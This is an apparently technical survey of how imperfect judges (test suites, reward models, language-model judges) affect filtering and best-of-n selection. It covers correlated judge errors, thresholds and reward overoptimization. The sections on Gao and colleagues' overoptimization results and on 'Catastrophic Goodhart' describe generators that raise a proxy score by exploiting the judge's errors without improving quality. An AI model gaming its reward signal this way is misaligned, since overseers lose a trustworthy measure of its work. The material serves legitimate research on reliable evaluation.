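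Pr( the selected output is one of the judge's errors ) ≤ N · e.

The bound holds even if the selection rule picks an error whenever one is available. What it guarantees depends on the numbers:

| Judge's error share e | Samples N | Bound on selecting an error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 100% |
| 1 in 20 | 20 | 100% |

The last two rows guarantee nothing, since no probability exceeds 100%. A judge with 95% accuracy would look good in most published comparisons, but it has no guarantee with 20 or more samples.

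For filtering, we can calculate the exact share of accepted outputs that are wrong, rather than a bound. This share is f(1 − p)/s, the chance of a false accept on one draw times the average number of draws per accepted output. It is 2.5% × 2 = 5% on the easy task and 4.95% × 17 = 84% on the hard one. The judge's errors matter in proportion to how many draws the generator needs per accepted output. On the easy task, 5% of accepted outputs will be wrong even if a user collects thousands.

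Both calculations need the judge's error share on the specific task. A judge with an average error share of one in 1,000 across 100 tasks might make no errors on 99 of them and err on 10% of outputs on the other, where ten samples exhaust the bound. Real test suites behave somewhat like this. On CodeContests, Iyengar found that the public tests accepted no wrong programs for most problems but many for a few.

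### Weak programmers and incomplete tests

Stroebl and colleagues measured the ceiling in 2024 on HumanEval and MBPP, a similar set of small Python tasks. They used the original tests as the judge and the expanded suites, HumanEval+ and MBPP+, as the true standard. For each task and model, they used at least 200 programs on HumanEval and 50 on MBPP. The models included GPT-4o and the Llama 3.1, Code Llama and Command families, all now long out of date.

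Weaker models' accepted programs were wrong more often, and the share that were wrong rose almost linearly as single-sample accuracy fell. For several models, the share of accepted programs that were correct was lower than GPT-4o's success rate on a single attempt, so those models could not have matched one GPT-4o answer with any number of samples. Most of the effect came from tasks with poor tests. On 70 of 150 HumanEval+ tasks, fewer than 90% of the programs that passed the original tests were correct. One of these accepted programs was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list, but it also rounded each of them down to an integer. The original tests missed the error because they contained only integers.

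Iyengar re-analysed these samples in 2026 and found that the false-accept rate instead rises with model capability. The original HumanEval tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those by GPT-4o. Across 17 models, the rank correlation between capability and false-accept rate was 0.97. This is probably because a strong model's wrong programs fail only on unusual inputs.

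The two findings are compatible because one is about the share of accepted programs that are wrong, and the other is about the share of wrong programs that the tests accept. Suppose the weak model solves 10% of tasks and the strong one 85%, and the tests accept every correct program. With the false-accept rates above, 88% of the weak model's accepted programs are correct, compared with 95% of the strong model's. The tests accept a much larger share of the strong model's wrong programs, but it writes so few of them that its accepted programs are still more likely to be correct.

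Iyengar also ran 80,403 programs from CodeContests and found the same ordering among three generators. These programs also come from models of 2024 or earlier, so the percentages are weak evidence about current models. In practice, a test suite's false-accept rate needs to be measured again whenever the generator changes.

Unlike a test suite, a reward model has an adjustable threshold, the score an answer needs to pass. With a fixed threshold, 16 of 19 reward models accepted more wrong mathematics answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model than from the 8-billion-parameter one. When Iyengar adjusted the threshold for each generator so that 90% of its correct answers passed, only 9 of the 19 did so, which is what would be expected by chance.

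### When a wrong answer costs more than none

In Iyengar's formula, more samples never reduce success, because a wrong answer counts the same as no answer. Stroebl and colleagues also considered cases where a wrong program does harm, for instance by introducing a bug nobody notices. They gave a correct program a value of 1, no program a value of 0, and a wrong program a penalty between 0 and 8, and looked for the number of attempts with the highest average reward.

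The best number was often below ten, even with free computation. With a cost of 4, it was five or fewer for all four of the Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models they plotted. For some combinations it was zero, so the user would do better not to use the model.

This may seem odd, since each attempt at a given task has the same chance of success as the one before. The explanation is that the tasks differ. The model solves the easy ones in the first few attempts, so a task that is still unsolved is probably hard, and on hard tasks a larger share of accepted programs is wrong. Stroebl and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified model based on Llama 3.1 8B. In it, 58% of tasks are easy, with a success rate of 87% per attempt, and the rest are hard, with a success rate of 13%. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. These values give the following chances for each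 attempt, provided that the tests have rejected all earlier ones:

| Attempt | The task is hard | Tests accept a correct program | Tests accept a wrong program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42% | 56% | 11% |
| 2 | 83% | 26% | 19% |
| 3 | 97% | 15% | 21% |

If a wrong program does as much harm as a correct one does good, only the first two attempts are worthwhile. If it does four times as much harm, only the first attempt is worthwhile, and at ten times, none is.

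The best number of attempts varied between models for reasons the researchers could not identify. For the Code Llama and Command families, the share of wrong programs grew more slowly with the number of attempts, so more attempts were worthwhile when a wrong program did little harm. The study doesn't establish how much harm a wrong program does in practice, which will differ greatly between a throwaway script and a payment system.

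### Asking more judges

One remedy is to ask several judges and accept an output only if most of them accept it. As with repeated questions to a SAT oracle, this works well if the errors are independent. With t = 0.95 and f = 0.05, a majority of three judges would raise the precision on the hard task from 16% to 58%, and a majority of five to 90%. But if all the judges make the same mistakes, the precision stays at 16%.

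Iyengar models the cases in between by giving each candidate its own probability of being accepted on a call to a judge. As the number of calls grows, a majority vote accepts almost every candidate whose probability is above one half and rejects almost every candidate whose probability is below it, whether or not the candidate is correct.

Let T_k and F_k be the true-accept and false-accept rates of a majority of k calls. The precision depends on the judge only through the ratio of these rates, so k calls give a lower precision than one call exactly when

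F_k / F_1 > T_k / T_1.

Voting lowers precision if it raises the acceptance rate of wrong answers by a larger factor than that of correct ones. Suppose a judge has a 75% chance per call of accepting each of 60% of the wrong answers, and a 5% chance of accepting each of the rest. A single call then accepts 47% of wrong answers, and a very large majority vote accepts 60%. If every call accepts the same 90% of correct answers, voting doesn't increase their acceptance, and for a generator with a 40% success rate, precision falls from 56% to 50%. But voting can also raise precision despite accepting more wrong answers. If each correct answer instead had a 60% chance of acceptance per call, a very large vote would accept them all, and precision would rise from 46% to 53%.

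Iyengar tested the condition with eight language-model judges on answers to MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. A third of the 11,015 wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the judges. Replacing one call to a randomly chosen judge with a majority vote of nine such calls raised the acceptance rate of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4% and that of correct answers from 93.1% to 95.5%. The rate for wrong answers rose by the larger factor, so the condition holds for the pooled answers. Nine calls lowered precision on 61% of the problems, but average precision barely changed, and the share of problems with a correct final answer changed by at most 0.3 percentage points.

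On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the same judges shared fewer of their mistakes. Using nine calls reduced the acceptance rate for wrong answers by a quarter and raised the rate for correct answers by 7%. With 64 samples per question, success rose by 4.8 percentage points. Whether more judges are worth using therefore depends on the task, and a small set of labelled answers is enough to find out.

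Newer and more accurate judges also share their errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on choosing the better response in 400 pairs from RewardBench, a test set for judges. Each was right 91 to 93% of the time, but they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The correlation between their errors averaged 0.56, although the models come from three different companies.

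A standard formula converts such a correlation into an effective number of independent judges. For n judges with an average error correlation ρ, it is

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

The formula gives an effective number of 1.4 for the three judges above. For ten judges made from five small open models, each with two different prompts, the average correlation was 0.21 and the effective number was 3.5. The formula describes how much the judges' average error rate would vary, not how accurate a majority vote would be. When Hossain and colleagues added five weaker open models to six frontier ones, the effective number doubled from 1.9 to 3.8, and the majority was right on 91.5% of pairs, up from 90%. The trio of GPT, Claude and Grok did better alone, at 93.3%.

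Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found a similar overlap among nine somewhat older models from seven families. Their main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the majority of 100 human annotators defined the right answer. The nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges of the same accuracy. Some items are ambiguous, but the effective number was only 2.7 even on those where at least 80% of the annotators agreed. Having the models reason step by step before answering made their errors more similar. The best single judge did about as well as the panel on one set of sentences and better on the other tasks, though identifying it requires labelled data.

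### Making the judge stricter

If the judge gives a score, the user can also raise the threshold for acceptance, which lowers both the true-accept and false-accept rates. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows this trade-off by plotting the highest true-accept rate available (vertical axis) at each false-accept rate (horizontal axis). The curve runs from the origin, where the threshold accepts nothing, to the top right, where it accepts everything.

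Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025) prove in *ROC-n-reroll* that, for a given task, the generator's success rate and this curve completely determine the accuracy of filtering. Filtering multiplies the odds of a correct output by t/f, which is the slope of the straight line from the origin to the chosen point on the curve. If the curve is concave (it bends steadily downwards), a stricter threshold never lowers this slope, so the user can trade more draws for higher precision.

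How far this can go depends on the curve's own slope at the origin. If that slope is m, the precision approaches

mp / (mp + 1 − p)

as the threshold rises. Choosing the highest-scoring of many samples leads to the same limit. If some correct outputs score higher than every wrong one, the precision can reach 100%.

The two invented judges below have the same error rates at a lenient threshold. The table gives their precision when the generator succeeds once in a hundred draws.

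| Threshold | Judge A: t and f | Precision | Judge B: t and f | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 95% and 5% | 16% | 95% and 5% | 16% |
| Stricter | 60% and 0.5% | 55% | 60% and 3% | 17% |
| Strictest | 20% and 0.05% | 80% | 20% and 1% | 17% |

A strict threshold is worth using with judge A, although it takes about 400 draws to get each accepted output. Judge B's highest scores are hardly more reliable than its middle ones, so a stricter threshold only wastes samples. If a judge gives its very highest scores to wrong outputs, its curve isn't concave, and a stricter threshold can reduce precision to zero.

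Common summaries of a judge's quality can hide these differences. Youden's index is the true-accept rate t minus the false-accept rate f. It follows from the results of Mukherjee and colleagues that filtering raises the share of correct outputs by p(1 − p)(t − f)/s, so for a given acceptance rate s, a higher index is always better. But judges with the same index can have very different acceptance rates. Judges with t = 0.95 and f = 0.05, t = 1 and f = 0.1, and t = 0.9 and f = 0 all have an index of 0.9, but their precisions on the hard task are 16%, 9% and 100%, respectively.

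The right threshold also depends on how many samples the user can generate. Iyengar studied a language model that judged patches for SWE-bench Verified, using 22 attempts by the same agent at each issue. With one attempt, submitting the patch unchecked resolved 32.5% of issues. Submitting it only if the judge gave it a score of at least 0.5 resolved 25.1%, because the judge rejected some correct patches and there was no second attempt to replace them. Iyengar's planning method chose a lenient threshold for two attempts and a stricter one for four or more.

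A trial with few samples can't show how well a judge will work with many. With a small budget the user needs a lenient threshold, so the results depend on the upper right of the ROC curve. A large budget allows strict thresholds, which depend on the part near the origin. Dorner and colleagues prove that any accuracy observed up to some budget is fully consistent with judges whose accuracy then rises to 100% and with others whose accuracy falls to zero. If the curve is concave, accuracy can't fall, but it may still stop improving at once or climb to 100%.

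They observed a milder version of this on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with a small Qwen model as the generator and two larger ones, with 4 billion and 32 billion parameters, as judges. With few samples per problem, both judges gave the same accuracy, so a developer would have had good reason to choose the smaller one, which needs less compute. With more samples, the larger judge gave clearly higher accuracy.

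## Choosing the highest-scoring output

The right threshold for a filter depends on how many samples the user can generate. Best-of-n needs no threshold, because the number of samples determines how strict the selection is. With ten samples, the chosen output usually comes from roughly the top tenth of what the generator produces, and with 1,000, from roughly the top thousandth.

### The top of the score range

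Rank all the outputs that a generator might produce for a task by the judge's score, from u = 0 for the lowest to u = 1 for the highest. Let Q(u) be the share of outputs at rank u that are correct. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, start from a standard identity for the accuracy of best-of-n:

V_n = ∫ Q(u) · n · u^(n−1) du, with u running from 0 to 1.

Choosing the highest-scoring of n outputs multiplies the probability density of an output at rank u by n · u^(n−1), where u runs from 0 for the lowest score to 1 for the highest. This factor is never more than n. As n grows, almost all of the selected outputs come from the top of the ranking. The top 1% of outputs supplies 10% of the selected ones when n is 10, 47% when n is 64 and 92% when n is 256.

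Two judges that differ only on the top-scoring 1% of outputs will look almost the same when averaged over typical outputs, but their best-of-n accuracy can differ by up to 92 percentage points with 256 samples.

The identity depends only on the order of the scores, so stretching or squeezing the judge's scale makes no difference. It also implies, as Gui and colleagues prove, that accuracy can start to fall as n grows only if Q falls somewhere, meaning that some higher-scoring outputs are less reliable than lower-scoring ones.

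### A large model in place of people

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, ran the experiment that most later work builds on. Measuring overoptimization takes many human verdicts, which are expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They had this "gold" model compare 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its verdicts. They then used one of these proxies as the judge in best-of-n and the gold model as the true standard.

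As n increased, the proxy's score for the chosen answer kept rising. The gold score rose at first and then fell. A simple curve fits the gold score well:

R(d) = d · (α − βd), where d = √KL.

Here R is the gain over the generator's average answer, and KL is the KL divergence from the base distribution. α describes how fast quality improves at the start, and β describes how strongly the curve then bends down. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β), where it equals α²/(4β). Gao and colleagues chose this curve after seeing data for up to 1,000 samples, and it still fitted when they tested it with up to 60,000.

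They calculated the divergence with the formula

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

The divergence is the average logarithm of the density ratio n · u^(n−1) over the selected outputs. That logarithm is log n + (n − 1) · log u, and log u averages −1/n, so the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. This is 1.4 for ten samples, 5.9 for 1,000 and 10.0 for 60,000. Each further unit of divergence requires almost three times as many samples.

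Many papers treated the formula for the divergence as exact, but *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that it is only an upper bound. If a generator has just two possible answers, each with probability one half, best-of-n can at most double the probability of the better one. The divergence therefore never exceeds log 2, or 0.69, while the formula gives 3.6 for 100 samples. The formula is nearly exact when answers are long, rarely repeat and all receive different scores.

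Larger proxies reached higher peak gold scores, and both α and β changed smoothly with the logarithm of the proxy's size. Proxies of every size were barely better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Beyond that point, more data led to higher gold scores and less decline. The generator's size had less effect. A generator with 6 billion parameters started from a higher gold score than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from selection, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence.

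These curves are averages over many prompts, and the curve can look quite different for a single prompt, such as the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?"

| Samples | Chosen answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The gold model scored the pothole above the sponge, so it makes mistakes too. The experiment measures how far a proxy departs from the gold model, and Gao and colleagues note that it does not measure how far the gold model departs from what people want.

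Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias repeated the experiment in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), using a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the peak gain grows only as the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) reports that the judge's size still matters when the judge is used to train a generator.

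Random noise in the proxy's scores can't by itself explain why the gold score falls. Suppose the proxy's score is the true quality plus independent noise, and both follow normal distributions. If quality and noise have equal variances, answers that score two points above the mean are, on average, one point better than the mean. Selection then yields half the improvement the scores suggest, but a higher score still means a better answer on average, however high the score. Gao and colleagues suspected the decline came from answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in its training data, the proxy may keep giving them higher scores after extra length has stopped helping.

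### The best correct answer against the best wrong one

The decline is simpler to describe for problems whose answers are either right or wrong. In *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026) describe best-of-n as succeeding if the highest-scoring correct answer in the sample scores higher than the highest-scoring wrong one.

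With two samples, only the judge's pairwise accuracy matters. This is the probability a that a random correct answer scores higher than a random wrong one. If the generator succeeds with probability p, both samples are correct with probability p², and exactly one is correct with probability 2p(1 − p). The chance of success is therefore p² + 2p(1 − p)a, which exceeds p by

p(1 − p)(2a − 1).

So two samples beat one exactly when pairwise accuracy is above 50%.

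With many samples, there are about np correct answers and n(1 − p) wrong ones, and only the top score in each group counts. The result then depends on the upper tails of the two score distributions, which describe how quickly very high scores become rare. Pairwise accuracy reveals little about this. Yano and colleagues distinguish four cases:

| Pairwise accuracy | Upper tail that dominates | Accuracy as n grows |
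|---|---|---|
| Above 50% | Correct answers | Rises towards 100% |
| Below 50% | Correct answers | Falls, then recovers towards 100% |
| Above 50% | Wrong answers | Rises, then falls towards zero |
| Below 50% | Wrong answers | Falls towards zero |

The third case is overoptimization, and a trial with few samples makes it look like the first.

If the scores follow normal distributions, the highest of n scores is roughly μ + σ√(2 log n), where μ is the mean and σ the standard deviation, or spread. A higher mean gives correct answers a fixed advantage. A larger spread gives wrong answers an advantage that grows with n, so they eventually win. Setting the two maxima equal gives the turnover point:

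n* = exp( (μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²) ),

where c stands for correct and w for wrong.

Suppose wrong answers have a mean score of 0 and a spread of 1.3, and correct answers have a mean of 1 and a spread of 1.0. The judge then ranks 73% of mixed pairs correctly. The turnover is at exp(1/0.18), or about 259 samples, where the formula puts both maxima at 4.3. For a generator that succeeds half the time, numerical integration gives the following accuracies:

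| Samples | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 61% |
| 15 | 71% |
| 259 | 64% |
| 1,000 | 57% |
| 10,000 | 43% |

Accuracy peaks at around 15 samples, long before the calculated turnover. In this example, scores near 2.4 are the most reliable. About 5% of outputs score higher than that, and 73% of the outputs with such a score are correct. Higher scores are less reliable, and above about 4.6 most outputs are wrong. Yano and colleagues describe n* as a rough scale for the crossover, not the best number of samples. Here, a user who stopped at n* would already have lost seven points of accuracy.

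With an imperfect judge, drawing more samples reduces the chance of failure slowly, even when the scores of correct answers are more spread out than those of incorrect ones. If the scores are normally distributed, the chance of failure shrinks only roughly as a power of the number of samples, whereas with a perfect judge it shrinks exponentially.

### Scores from real reward models

Yano and colleagues tested their account on the samples that Brown and colleagues had collected for *Large Language Monkeys*. These contain 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 problem-generator pairs, with problems drawn from three mathematics datasets and CodeContests. Six reward models that ranked highly on a public benchmark scored the answers.

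The researchers reported the mean and variance of the scores for three combinations of a generator and a mathematics dataset, each with six reward models, for 18 comparisons in total. Correct answers had the higher mean in all 18, and wrong answers had the larger variance in 16. When problems were examined individually, correct answers had the higher mean and wrong answers the larger spread in about 71% of cases. If the scores were normally distributed, best-of-n would fail in all of these cases for large enough n.

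Yet in the results for individual reward models, average accuracy was still rising at the largest sample size. With one 8-billion-parameter reward model from the Skywork series, it rose from 33.5% with 32 samples to 39.5% with 8,192. In the subset of cases where overoptimization occurred, accuracy fell from 15.7% to 4.9% over the same range. Because these cases were selected for their decline, the figures indicate how severe the effect can be but not how common it is.

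The average results differ from the theory partly because the turnover can come extremely late. For the same Skywork model and answers by Pythia-12B, a weak generator, the pooled variances were 19 for correct answers and 20 for wrong ones, so the formula places the turnover at more than 10^80 samples. For answers by Llama-3-8B to school mathematics problems, it gives only about 125 samples, because wrong answers had more than three times the variance of correct ones.

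Even this early turnover may be misleading. The wrong answers' scores in that comparison were skewed towards low values, so much of their extra variance came from answers that the judge rated very poorly, which never win best-of-n. A large variance is dangerous only if it extends to the highest scores, and most of the reported distributions for this generator are skewed towards low scores.

Gui and colleagues also found that selecting the highest-scoring answers usually raised the share of correct ones. They examined 13 reward models on five tasks, with 32 answers per prompt. In 59 of the 65 combinations, the top eighth of answers by score contained a larger share of correct answers than the full sample. The other six combinations were all on MBPP+, a set of Python tasks with expanded tests. On those tasks, three reward models did best with a single sample, and choosing the highest-scoring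 of 32 answers lowered accuracy by 8 to 17 percentage points. A fourth did best with two samples, after which its accuracy fell by 6 points.

However, this test used only 32 answers per prompt, so it could not detect a fault in the top 1% of scores, which larger searches would reach.

### Stopping before the turnover

A user who knew the two score distributions for a problem could calculate the turnover and stop there. At the time of use, however, nobody knows which answers are correct. Yano and colleagues propose a rule that needs only the scores:

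1. Draw at least 32 answers and score them.
2. Fit two overlapping normal distributions to the scores. Treat the one with the higher mean as the correct answers and the other as the wrong ones.
3. If the lower distribution has the larger spread, calculate n* from the fitted values. If n* is no larger than the number of samples already drawn, stop and return the answer with the highest score.
4. Otherwise, draw another answer and repeat, up to the planned budget.

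The rule mostly saved computation. With the Skywork model, it used 28% fewer samples than a fixed budget of 8,192, and average accuracy changed by at most 0.1 percentage points. With a reward model from the Allen Institute for AI, it used 32% fewer samples and raised average accuracy from 34.3% to 35.0%.

In the cases with overoptimization, the rule recovered only part of the loss. With the Skywork model, it reached 8.6% accuracy, compared with 4.9% for the full budget, but stopping at 32 samples would have given 15.7%. This could have happened because the rule estimated the turnover too late, as in the invented example.

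Step 2 goes wrong if the judge scores wrong answers higher on average, which happened in 11% of cases. In most of these, the rule does not stop and behaves like ordinary best-of-n. The rule does harm only if the correct answers also have the larger spread, because accuracy would then recover with more samples. That combination occurred in 1.4% of cases. Requiring a gap of at least one point between the two mean scores reduced this to 0.4%, but the rule could then act in fewer of the cases where it helps.

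### Errors with heavy tails

So far, the scores have followed normal distributions, in which extreme values are very rare. In a heavy-tailed distribution, the chance of a value above t shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential function of t, so huge values occasionally occur, as they do in financial returns. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines what happens when a judge's errors are heavy-tailed. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target.

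"Catastrophic Goodhart" writes the judge's score as U = V + X, where V is the quality by the true standard and X is the error. Its main result concerns the KL penalty, which developers use in training to keep a generator close to the original. If the original generator's scores are heavy-tailed, there are generators with an average score as high as one likes and a KL divergence from the original as close to zero as one likes.

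We can construct one by choosing a large threshold t and raising the probability of outputs that score above t to c/t. These outputs then contribute at least c to the average score, because each scores at least t. The table gives the resulting KL divergence for c = 10 when the original probability of a score above t is 1/t³ (heavy tail) and when it is e^(−t) (light tail).

| Threshold t | New probability of a score above t | KL, heavy tail | KL, light tail |
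|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.67 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.02 | 9.99 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.00 |

When the scores have a heavy tail, the generator can produce its ordinary outputs 99.999% of the time and an output with an enormous score the rest of the time, while barely increasing the divergence. When the tail is light, such outputs were so unlikely to begin with that the divergence penalty for producing them more often cancels the gain in score.

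If the true quality V is light-tailed, a KL divergence near zero also means that average quality can barely have changed, so nearly all the extra score is error. A KL penalty therefore doesn't rule out a generator that scores very high but is no better than it was at the start. This part of the argument doesn't require error and quality to be independent.

The theorem guarantees that such generators exist, but not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that ordinary training with a small penalty would increase both the score and the divergence without limit, and quality might then rise too. They are more worried about methods that hold the divergence at a fixed value. Under these methods, a generator can raise its score by making its errors more extreme, but it must then make them rarer or lower the quality of its answers. They expect that lowering quality would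 raise the score more, so average quality would probably end up close to where it started.

Best-of-n can't produce these generators with a small n, because it never makes an output more than n times as likely. A second pair of theorems covers a procedure closer to best-of-n, which keeps only outputs whose score exceeds a threshold. Both theorems assume that error and quality are independent. As the threshold rises, average quality returns to its starting level if the error is heavy-tailed and the quality has a sufficiently lighter tail. It grows without limit if the error has a tail lighter than any exponential and quality has no upper limit.

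A simple case shows why the tail makes this difference. Suppose half of all answers are correct, and the judge's score is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, plus an independent error. The table gives the probability that an answer with a particular score is correct, for three kinds of error:

| Score | Normal error | Laplace error | Heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 92% | 73% | 75% |
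| 10 | 99.99% | 73% | 60% |
| 100 | Almost 100% | 73% | 51% |

(The normal error has a standard deviation of 1, the Laplace error, whose tail is exactly exponential, has a scale of 1, and the heavy-tailed one follows Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom.)

A wrong answer needs an error of 10 to score 10, while a correct one needs only 9. Under the normal distribution, an error of 9 is thousands of times more likely than an error of 10, so an answer that scores 10 is almost certainly correct. The two errors are about equally likely under the heavy-tailed distribution, so the score is little evidence that the answer is correct. Gui and colleagues prove a general version of this result for cases where quality has an upper limit. As n grows, the quality of the best-of-n output approaches that limit if the errors are normal, levels off if they follow a Laplace distribution, and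 returns to the generator's average if they are heavy-tailed.

### How realistic the assumptions are

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. Scores for text from a language model looked roughly normally distributed. The larger reward model's scores for random token strings were ambiguous. The researchers also searched directly for inputs with very high scores. A generator that produced the best of these 1% of the time would add 13.35 units of KL divergence and raise the average score by only about 0.02, so the input was useless for exploiting the judge.

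This is moderately good evidence against heavy tails in those two models, which are small and old by today's standards. But it concerns the scores rather than the errors, which are what the theorems about thresholds cover, and nobody can search all possible inputs. Newer judges may also differ. An agent's rewards from trading, for example, are naturally heavy-tailed.

Scores with an upper limit can't, strictly speaking, be heavy-tailed, so capping them is an obvious precaution. Capping worked in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) for a method that uses the reward while the model is still writing. In best-of-n, compressing the scores without changing their order doesn't affect which output is chosen. A hard cap can, because all outputs above it tie, and choosing among them at random amounts to filtering with a threshold. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) instead proposes selecting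 more cautiously when the scores look heavy-tailed. If the true standard is itself heavy-tailed, as with trading profits, a cap introduces its own error because it removes the agent's incentive to pursue very large gains or avoid very large losses.

The assumption of independent errors is much less realistic. The reward models Kwa and colleagues examined appeared to be light-tailed, and if light-tailed errors were also independent of quality, there should have been no decline. But Gao and colleagues observed a clear decline. Kwa and colleagues think the errors depend on quality, perhaps because the features that inflate an answer's score also make the answer worse.

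Kwa and colleagues give an example in which a judge is right on average at every level of quality, yet stricter selection eventually stops improving the answers. Quality follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For answers with quality between −1 and 1, the judge's error is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. For all others, the judge makes no error. A score of 8 almost certainly comes from a mediocre answer with a large positive error, because answers whose quality is truly 8 are so rare. As the score threshold rises, average quality therefore levels off. It approaches 1, not 0 as Kwa and colleagues state, because among the answers between −1 and 1, the best ones need the smallest error to pass.

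Gui and colleagues prove a related result for bounded quality. If the judge's errors are normally distributed with a spread that depends on quality, the quality of the best-of-n output converges, as n grows, to the level where the spread is largest. If the judge is least consistent on bad answers, best-of-n ends up worse than picking at random. The invented example with spreads of 1.0 and 1.3 is the simplest case. Its errors are light-tailed and average zero for both groups, yet accuracy falls below that of a single sample after a little more than 3,000 draws.

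## Judging unfinished answers step by step

Filtering and best-of-n use the judge only on finished answers, so even a flawless judge can't help the generator while it is writing. Stepwise guidance uses the judge during writing, so it can help at that stage. It is the closest counterpart to the satisfiability search, which checked one variable at a time.

### Steering with exact values

A value function gives the value V of each unfinished answer, which is the unaided generator's chance of finishing it correctly or, with graded rewards, its average final reward. Anyone who knew V exactly could steer the generator by adjusting the probability of each possible next step:

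new probability = old probability × V(with the step) / V(without it).

Multiplying these adjustments over a whole answer cancels the intermediate values and leaves the value of the finished answer, 1 if correct or 0 if wrong, divided by the generator's success rate p. Every correct answer becomes 1/p times as likely and every wrong one becomes impossible, as they would with a perfect filter.

Rohatgi and colleagues use a small example that makes it easy to calculate how much work steering saves. A generator writes strings of a's, b's and c's, choosing each letter at random, and a string is correct if it contains no c. With r letters still to come, a string with no c so far has value (2/3)^r. Adding an a or a b raises the value by a factor of 3/2, so the probability of each rises from 1/3 to 1/2, and the probability of c falls to zero. For strings of 100 letters, a filter would need about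 4 × 10^17 draws on average to find one correct string, while steering needs 300 values, three for each position.

Better use of a finished-answer judge can't close this gap. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that if an algorithm can only sample from the generator and score finished answers, the number of scores it needs in the worst case grows in proportion to the largest density ratio, which can double with every step.

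*On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (Botta, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives two more examples of tasks that are hard without a process judge. In the first, a generator writes D binary digits. It chooses the first D − 1 by coin flip, then picks the last so that the number of ones is odd, unless the first D − 1 digits match a single secret string, in which case it makes the number even. The task is to produce a string with an even number of ones that this generator could write. Wrong guesses give no hint of the secret string, so an algorithm has to try on the order of 2^(D−1) beginnings. In the second example, the digits select numbers from a list, and the selected numbers must add up to a given total. Checking a selection only requires adding it up, but finding one that works is NP-hard.

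If a process judge could determine which beginnings can still lead to an acceptable string that the generator can write, either task would need at most two questions per digit. But this moves the difficulty to the judge, because deciding whether a total is still reachable is itself NP-hard.

### Why a yes or no is less useful than a value

A yes-or-no process judge can find a correct answer, but it distorts how often each correct answer appears. Botta and colleagues illustrate this with strings of coin flips that must contain at least one zero. With two digits, the acceptable strings are 00, 01 and 10, and a filter would return them equally often. A yes-or-no judge accepts either 0 or 1 as the first digit, because both can still lead to an acceptable string. After a 1 it accepts only a 0, so 10 comes up half the time and the other two a quarter of the time each. Steering with the value function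 makes all three equally likely again. The value is 1 after a 0 and 1/2 after a 1, so the generator starts with a 0 two-thirds of the time.

This distortion also affects ordinary text. Rohatgi and colleagues asked a small language model for a one-sentence story without the letter "e", and blocked every token (a word or piece of a word) that contained it. In one story, a character bought "two hamburgars". The judge had accepted the beginning of that word, although every good way to continue it needed an "e".

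Steering also requires sampling in proportion to the values. Greedy search, which always takes the step with the highest value, can fail even if every value is exact. Suppose a string has 20 random binary digits. If it starts with 1, its reward is always 1/512. If it starts with 0, its reward is 1 when the last ten digits are all zeros and nothing otherwise, which averages 1/1,024. Greedy search starts with 1 and gets a reward of 1/512. A sampler starts with 0 a third of the time and is then steered to a reward of 1. Beam search, which keeps several of the highest-valued beginnings at each step, also ends with a reward of 1/512, even if it keeps 512 beginnings. The values measure how well the generator would do on average without guidance, but with guidance it can do far better after starting with 0 than after starting with 1.

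### How small errors add up

In practice nobody has exact values. Suppose that in the three-letter example, the judge overvalues every string that ends in a by 10%. The steered generator then chooses a with probability 1.1/2.1, or 52.4%, instead of 50%. Every string is still correct, because the judge still gives a value of zero to anything with a c. But the excess of a's grows in proportion to the length of the string, while random variation grows only with its square root:

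| Length | Average excess of a's | Standard deviation | Chance of identifying the flawed sampler from one string |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.4 | 5 | 59% |
| 10,000 | 238 | 50 | 99% |

(The last column is for someone who sees one string, knows that it is equally likely to come from the exact or the flawed sampler, and guesses as well as possible.)

The bias is hard to notice at 100 letters, but at 10,000 the two samplers produce almost entirely different strings, even though the judge's error on any one string never exceeds 10%.

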